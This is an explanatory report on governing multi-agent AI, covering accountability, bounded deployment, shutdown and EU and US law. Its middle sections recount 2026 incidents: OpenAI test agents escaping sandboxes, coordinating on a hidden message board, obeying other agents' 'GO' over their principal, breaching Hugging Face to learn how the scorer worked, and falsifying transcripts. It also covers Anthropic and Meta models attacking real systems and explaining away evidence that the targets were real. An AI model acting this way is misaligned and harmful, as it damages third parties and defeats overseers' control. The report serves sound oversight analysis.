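# Governing multi-agent AI systems: accountability, attribution and shutdown

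## What multi-agent AI systems are and what their governance assumes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan a task, use tools, observe the results and continue. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. Organisations already use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and some of these agents have begun to deal with other organisations' agents. The laws and safety frameworks that govern AI mostly assume a simpler arrangement, in which an identifiable organisation is responsible for a system, runs it within set limits for a known purpose, and can reliably switch it off. How far those assumptions hold for multiple agents depends on how the agents work, how they come to interact and who is responsible for them.

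### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's Gradient Institute, divides the loop into three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available to it and observes the outcome, then starts again. This loop lets an agent notice that one approach has failed and try another, which a chatbot that answers once cannot do. Words such as "plan" and "negotiate" here describe the pattern of the output and do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

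Suppose a bicycle maker needs 5,000 brake levers and gives the job to a purchasing agent. In the first turn of the loop, the model writes a short plan and a request to look up the current stock. The model can only produce output, so a program around it, called the harness, runs the database query and feeds the answer, 400 levers, back as new input. The model then requests last year's prices, and the loop may continue for hundreds of turns. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, which here are the stock database, an email account and a login for suppliers' ordering sites. It often also supplies a memory, such as a file of notes kept between sessions. The harness can include checkpoints where a person must approve an action before it takes effect.

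*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists perception, reasoning, action and memory as the capacities that make a system agentic for governance purposes. In the purchasing agent, only reasoning comes mainly from the model. What the agent can perceive, do and remember depends on the surrounding software, which a different company may well have written.

An agent can divide a larger job among subagents. The purchasing agent, for example, can act as an orchestrator and start one subagent to search for suppliers, one to check safety certificates and one to negotiate the price. Each subagent runs its own loop and works only from what the orchestrator gave it and what it finds for itself. All three may use the same model, but Reid and colleagues treat each running copy as a separate agent with its own context. The orchestrator delegates authority as well as work. Because the negotiating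 subagent needs permission to place an order and the certificate checker does not, somebody has to make sure that each subagent receives only the permissions its part requires.

### How agents come to interact

The bicycle maker's orchestrator and its subagents form a designed team. One organisation set it up and can inspect and change every member. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a lead agent splits a literature review into parts and assigns each to a specialised subagent.

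When the negotiating subagent writes to the supplier's sales agent, agents with different owners are interacting. The bicycle maker does not control the sales agent and normally cannot read its instructions or logs. The two owners also have opposed interests, since the bicycle maker wants a low price and the supplier a high one. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of the Gradient study, names negotiation between a procurement agent and a supplier's fulfilment agent as a case for shared rules. The agents may operate under such rules, in what the study calls a federated setting, or they may meet in an open setting with no common authority over them.

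Agents can also interact through shared systems, even if nobody meant to connect them and they never exchange messages. The bicycle maker might run a separate agent that plans factory shifts and reads the same stock spreadsheet as the purchasing agent. If the purchasing agent enters 5,000 brake levers as "arriving Monday" before the supplier has confirmed, the planning agent may schedule a week of assembly that can't be finished if the levers don't arrive. Reid and colleagues report that agents working for different people in an organisation can already encounter each other this way through documents, calendars and codebases.

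The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a list had existed and been corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them there had never been one. This is a single case, but checking each agent separately would probably have missed the problem, because most of them were reasoning sensibly from a misleading file.

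Designed teams of agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and concluded that organisations have several agents but rarely connect them on purpose. They had seen no organisation link agents across several business functions. Coding tools are the main exception, because they start worker agents for parts of a task. The purchasing example is therefore somewhat ahead of ordinary practice, but the accidental interaction in the spreadsheet requires only two agents and one file.

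### Who stands behind an agent

Several parties can have a hand in one agent, and several duties can follow from one failure.

| Term | Meaning | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts | The bicycle maker for the purchasing agent, the supplier for the sales agent |
| Developer | The organisation that trains the underlying model | An AI company that knows nothing of the purchase |
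| Deployer | The organisation or person that puts an agent to use and sets its permissions | The bicycle maker for its agents, the supplier for the sales agent |
| Attribution | Establishing which agent and which action caused an outcome, and which principal the agent belonged to | Finding the message that led to a mistaken order |
| Accountability | The duty of an identified party to explain an outcome, correct it and bear its consequences | Explaining the order and putting it right |
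| Liability | A legal obligation to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty | Paying for the loss |

EU law uses "provider" for a role related to the developer's but wider. Often a vendor in the middle also buys access to a model and sells a finished agent or a kit for building one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found control divided among these roles. According to the index, the platform and its customer jointly produce the deployed agent when the product is for businesses. The platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use it, and customers have no way to inspect how the model works.

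The toolkits also leave some controls to the customer. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, for example, includes input and output filters and a tracing function. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the deployer must add its own control to narrow permissions when one agent hands work to another.

The developer may see very little of what an agent does. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that it could examine single tool calls but had no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session of agent activity. A developer may therefore be unable to tell that a purchase took place.

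Suppose that halfway through the negotiation, the supplier's agent switches from quoting single levers to boxes of ten. The negotiating subagent confirms "5,000", and the bicycle maker has ordered 50,000 levers. Attribution leads first to the supplier's agent, which changed the unit, though one could argue that the subagent should have noticed. Accountability lies with the bicycle maker, which deployed the purchasing agent and has to explain the order to its auditors and try to cancel it. The software vendor could be liable if it had promised a spending cap that failed. A complete log of the negotiation would help only with attribution, and a contract that settles who pays would not help anyone find the error.

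### The three assumptions

The assumption of an identifiable responsible party is that, whenever an agent acts, those affected can find out in useful time which person or organisation had authority over it, and that this party can answer for what happened. A regulator relies on this when it requests information, orders a correction or imposes a fine, because each must be directed at someone. A supplier relies on it when shipping goods before payment. Reid and colleagues compare this to management. Just as leaders answer for their staff, somebody identifiable should answer for each agent, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. Current products often lack even a first step towards this, which is disclosing that the agent is an AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default to users or third parties for 21 of the 30 agents in their index.

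*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a proof, within a formal model of people and agents acting together, that an assumption behind accountability frameworks must fail once the agents' autonomy exceeds a computable threshold. The proof doesn't establish whether a real purchasing system exceeds that threshold, which is an empirical question. But it raises the possibility that some gaps in responsibility would remain even with better record-keeping.

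In a bounded deployment, the deployer can state in advance which systems, data and counterparties an agent will reach, and the agent stays within that list. Companies rely on deployments being bounded when they assess risks and test an agent before launch, because the results hold for the setting they tested. Regulators rely on it when they attach stricter duties to some uses than to others. Suppose the bicycle maker tested its agent with three known suppliers. In the first week, the search subagent finds a fourth on the web, and that supplier's agent brings in a freight broker's agent. Nobody has broken a rule, but the system in operation no longer matches the one the company tested.

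*Governance by Design* (2026) compares four governance frameworks and finds that they all stem from the question of how to keep an AI system from causing harm "in a bounded deployment context". *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) identifies a related assumption, that human operators review a system's outputs, but agents take sequences of consequential actions on their own. Even a test can reach beyond its intended setting, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's test agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

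Reliable shutdown means that someone with the authority to stop an agent can end its ability to act quickly enough to prevent or limit harm, and that the agent stays stopped. In a multi-agent system, shutdown has to cover the subagents, the credentials and any scheduled tasks. If the bicycle maker's purchasing manager closes the orchestrator, the negotiating subagent may still be running on the vendor's servers with a valid login to the supplier's site, and a scheduled task may repeat the order next Monday. Regulators' suspension orders and companies' emergency plans both depend on reliable shutdown. The decision to launch does too, because a company that can withdraw a faulty agent within minutes can accept more uncertainty beforehand.

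Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. The index is based on public information, so some agents may have stop functions that aren't publicly documented. The documented functions may also fail to stop every subagent. Developers have no way to shut down open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

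The assumptions also depend on one another. If an authority cannot identify the deployer, it does not know whom to order to stop the agent. The deployer, in turn, has to know where its agent went to know which logins to cancel.

### How many agents, and how closely people watch them

Agent use grew quickly in 2026, especially in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% reported scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

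Software developers were the first to adopt AI agents widely. Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Use is now growing faster in other fields. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of weekly business users of its agent tool, Codex, has grown 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales since February 2026, compared with fivefold among engineers, who had started earlier. By June, Codex produced 64% of the tokens (the small units of text and code that models read and write) that these customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined.

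Running several agents at once is less common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports, from Codex data, that weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June. More than 10% of users had three or more agents working at the same time at some point in a week. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once in the week examined, while 28.6% of users inside the company ran five or more. These figures count agents that one person runs side by side, mostly in separate workspaces. They indicate how many agents one person may have to supervise, but not how many agents affect one another.

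Bengio and colleagues conclude that agents' failures can do greater harm than those of other AI systems because "humans have fewer chances to intervene". A person can read an order drafted by a chatbot before sending it, whereas an agent sends the order itself. With several agents, an error can also pass from one to the next and grow before anyone sees it. However, Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence of such failures in deployed systems as limited.

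Anthropic's usage data support part of this. Anthropic estimated that, of nearly a million tool calls, 73% had a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Experienced users of its coding agent let it run without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newcomers, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve each action in advance, which works only while they can follow what it is doing. The estimates rely on Claude's classification of the calls, and Anthropic cannot see reviews that happen later in a customer's systems.

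Some companies have become more careful about removing the human check. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share of respondents that already let automated tests alone approve some changes to live systems, or were preparing to do so within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The drop may partly reflect who answered each survey, and more than half of the organisations surveyed in August were still prepared to let some changes go live before a person had looked at them.

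## How OpenAI's test agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 exercises in which an agent must attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to cut each agent off from the internet and from the other agents. The agents found unintended ways to exchange messages and get online, then used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

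OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the attack until a week after the attack had ended, even though it owned all the agents, ran them on infrastructure it controlled and employed the people who could stop them. Those conditions should have made it easy to tell whose agents had done something, keep them within bounds and switch them off.

### The warnings before the attack

The agents began exchanging messages during training, two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on 12 May asking whether any other agent could supply it. It left the note in a shared service that agents used to install software. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. By 26 May, some agents had internet access that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road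 ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, adds that an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service to leave messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The alert may have looked harmless because a hacking test also produces scanning when it works properly. Agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service the day before, but responders did not discover this until July.

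Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. The next day responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July, and the rebuild incidentally erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were online again and had a new message board. Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was open.

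OpenAI's repair dealt with a compromised piece of software but not with why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or see its importance. One team had seen the messages in late May and the 27 June responders had seen them again, but the information had not reached the people who decided whether the tests could restart.

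### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Agents compromised Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack by an unidentified agent system on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity in its research systems but showed no link to Hugging Face. While investigating the alert on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already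 replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside platform. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The match was partly luck. The 19 July alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, an attack that OpenAI describes as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have kept seeing itself as a worried customer, although Hugging Face could eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI.

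The responsible party, OpenAI, therefore existed throughout, and it came forward within a day of linking its agents to the attack. But assuming an identifiable party also means assuming that those affected can find it in time to act, and Hugging Face had to contain the attack before anyone could tell it whom to contact. OpenAI still had to explain what had happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (2026) reports that on 24 July the company promised a technical report but did not say when it would publish it. The following day Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, described a meeting with OpenAI executives. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, he had asked them for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences. OpenAI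 published its report on 26 August, five weeks after its first disclosure.

### How long it took to stop the agents

The attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI began trying to stop its agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's effort began with the alert six days later.

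| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new ExploitGym runs and removes 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| By 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has shut down, and OpenAI locks away the models |
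| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further, little-used copy from the same family |

The first attempt to stop the runs came five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These agents ran on a different unreleased model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They used material left over from earlier agents' runs, which had been closed without removing everything they produced.

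Besides ending the test, responders had to delete accounts, rebuild compromised machines, cut network connections and track down saved copies of the model. They found one of those copies six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down. OpenAI had fully blocked ExploitGym by 20 July, and its report describes no new intrusion after that. OpenAI had physical and legal control over every machine its agents ran on, but it still needed ten days from the alert to be sure that it had switched everything off.

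### The METR and Redwood investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran with reduced protections on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several technical milestones that single agents of similar ability would probably not have reached, partly because some agents risked ruining their own tasks by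 running experiments to help the others.

The agents formed a hierarchy that nobody had designed. One agent issued about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents also treated one another's messages as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because its task did not cover a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although OpenAI, the principal, had authorised nothing. Some agents refused to take part, but when the attack began, over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours soon joined it.

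The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

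The investigation was limited to seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, a period set by OpenAI. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not run the main model and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The investigation did not cover the messages in May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the strength of the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident. The account of the 27 June advice and the slow shutdown therefore comes from OpenAI, which says it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

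OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which ran on one of the two models involved in the attack.

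A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, where the *Brief independent investigation* was also posted, praised the work but said it was not truly independent, because the investigators' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they write that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The objection matters most for the questions that OpenAI left out and less for the headcounts, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had transcripts of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But they could not rule out tampering. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although every case they found was a small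 and obvious trial.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also did not publish the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues report only that agents were instructed to use the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

### Reduced safeguards and a boundary around each agent

OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because the test was meant to measure the most its models could do. It also had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not extended it to these evaluations. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the agents the instructions and surrounding software that its coding product normally uses. Their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than a hundredth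 of its previous level. OpenAI designed these tests itself, once it knew what to look for, but the results are a good reason not to use the July figures to predict how ordinary products will behave.

The exercises also pushed agents towards cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed more reasoning were more likely to find the board and take part. Commercial agents can also receive impossible tasks, such as ordering brake levers that no supplier has in stock, but their instructions seldom include attacking something.

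The least accurate assumption was that the deployment was bounded. OpenAI had stated the boundary in advance and built technical barriers to enforce it, which is more than many deployers do. But it had drawn the boundary around each agent separately, while all the agents depended on one shared service. A review of any one sandbox would have found an agent with a task and no direct internet connection, but would not have revealed that hundreds of agents could pool what they found.

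The aftermath was simpler because OpenAI owned all 1,200 agents. It could search every log, cancel every account and lock away every copy of the model without asking another company. If the agents had belonged to a dozen firms, each firm would have had only some of the messages, and if one had stopped its agents, the others' would have kept running.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Irregular, an outside firm that builds and runs such tests, had supplied the test environment. Claude was told in its prompt that the environment had no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between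 Anthropic and Irregular, so the models did not have to break out of it to reach those systems.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents on 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Hugging Face had detected the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, but nobody had detected these incidents before Anthropic's review. Without it, the affected organisations would probably not have known whom to hold responsible.

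The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In each of the four incidents, the agents worked alone and did not try to coordinate. The incidents therefore provide evidence about detection and about responsibility shared between companies, but little evidence about how agents affect one another.

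Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It later concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. One model stopped when it recognised a real target, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points.

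Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that there had been no sandbox escape. Meta did not name the affected company, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. The article also says Irregular had told Meta about the incident, which means Meta depended on its contractor to learn what its own model had done.

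### What the companies changed

*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that detection took so long and that none of the companies had watched the tests in real time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made live monitoring central to their response.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of these alerts is false. OpenAI is also writing rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and building tools to halt a whole class of evaluations at once. It paused some training of its newest models. In late August, it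 still had on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI improved it with the benefit of hindsight. An earlier alert alone would not have been enough, because staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that decision more directly by making uncertainty a reason to pause, whereas in June the run continued by default.

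Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations and some training, and has since resumed most of both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirming that the task can be solved, stating in the prompt what is off limits and monitoring continuously. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the live monitors would reliably catch such behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

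Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. As written, these terms are considerably broader than those OpenAI gave. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US representative Greg Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test its claims about safeguards while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has released the transcript of one incident.

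Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. The US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on 7 August asking for a timeline, the name of any federal agency it had notified, and who at Meta may approve running a model with reduced safeguards. She asked for answers by 7 September. On 17 September, the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence: 'rogue' agent incidents heighten calls for greater oversight* still described Meta as investigating.

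## Who has duties under AI laws and frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the public about the summer's incidents mostly in their own statements and on their own timetables. AI laws can require more, but each legal duty applies to a particular kind of company and starts with a particular event, such as selling a system, changing its purpose or discovering that it has hurt someone. The European Union's AI Act spreads duties along the supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the company that uses the finished product. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply only to companies that train the most powerful models. Singapore's government and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley have published voluntary guidance on agents.

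### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use, and does not define them. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its official help site, that agents are not a separate category. It considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", although it describes its thinking as preliminary.

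Article 3 of the Act defines the main roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. In the purchasing example, the company that trained the model is a model provider, the company that sells the agent software is a system provider, and the bicycle maker is a deployer. If the bicycle maker had built the agent itself using a bought-in model, it would be both provider and deployer.

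The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, postponed the Act's most demanding duties when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The dates below combine those already in the Act with the new ones, which AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
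|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | February 2025, with further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Document general-purpose models and, for the most capable, manage their risks | Model providers | August 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | System providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
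| Meet the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as machinery | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI already affects agents. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists them among the systems covered, alongside chatbots and voice assistants. The duty concerns systems intended to interact directly with people, so if the supplier's sales agent writes to a human buyer, its provider must make sure the buyer knows it is AI. The duty does not clearly apply when the agent writes only to the bicycle maker's negotiating subagent, because there is no person to tell.

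### Intended purpose and high-risk uses

Most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education and the administration of justice. None of the eight areas covers ordering brake levers.

"Intended purpose" means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This is hard to determine for an agent that can do almost any office task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not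 enough if the marketing promotes it. A vendor that advertises an agent for "any back-office job" could therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements even if no customer ever uses it to rank job applicants.

Under the draft, the Commission would also assess complex and agentic systems as a whole where their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, according to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI classification* concludes that a company can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a workflow among agents. If one agent gathers applications, a second summarises them and a third ranks the candidates, all three belong to one high-risk system, even though the first two might look harmless on their own.

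The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### How a deployer can become a provider

The Act anticipates that a system will change hands and change use. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, another company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of three things:

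- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the bicycle maker uses its purchasing agent to rank applicants for temporary assembly jobs. Under the third rule, the bicycle maker becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the software vendor stops being the provider of that system. The vendor must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A cautious vendor would probably include such a clause, which would leave the bicycle maker with all of the provider's duties and no right under Article 25 to the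 information it needs to fulfil them.

A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee in its original compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Agents change often, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that an agent's risks shift when its underlying model is updated, when it receives new tools or credentials, and when its surroundings change. A provider can plan for some of these changes but would struggle to plan for every agent its product might meet. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and the value chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

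*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. It recommends starting with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Compiling one is demanding but achievable for an agent with three tools. The inventory would go out of date within a day if an orchestrator wrote new instructions for each subagent and the subagents found their own suppliers on the web.

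Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free open-source tools are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models are not.

### Duties on companies that train general-purpose models

Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them and pass on enough information for other companies to build on them safely. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which broadly means that its capabilities rival those of the most advanced models and that harm could spread widely. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is classified this way.

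A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers of such models can comply. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a company following the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also test its model in realistic conditions, including with tools and the software that turns a model into an agent. The code lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems as things to consider. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) welcomed the code as the first governance framework to acknowledge risks that arise between agents.

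The code gives model providers a reason to run tests such as a small marketplace of agents, which could reveal a tendency to collude. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers cannot foresee every risk that appears once someone else has chosen the agent's tools and surroundings. Providers may not see those risks afterwards either, as Anthropic's difficulty in linking separate requests into one session indicates.

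A software vendor that only builds a product on a general-purpose model does not take on the model provider's duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company can take on some of those duties by altering the model itself beyond a set threshold, but these cover only the alteration. Giving the model a purchasing system, a memory and a company email account does not alter it in this sense, although these additions determine much of what the resulting agent can do.

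### Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws apply to fewer companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

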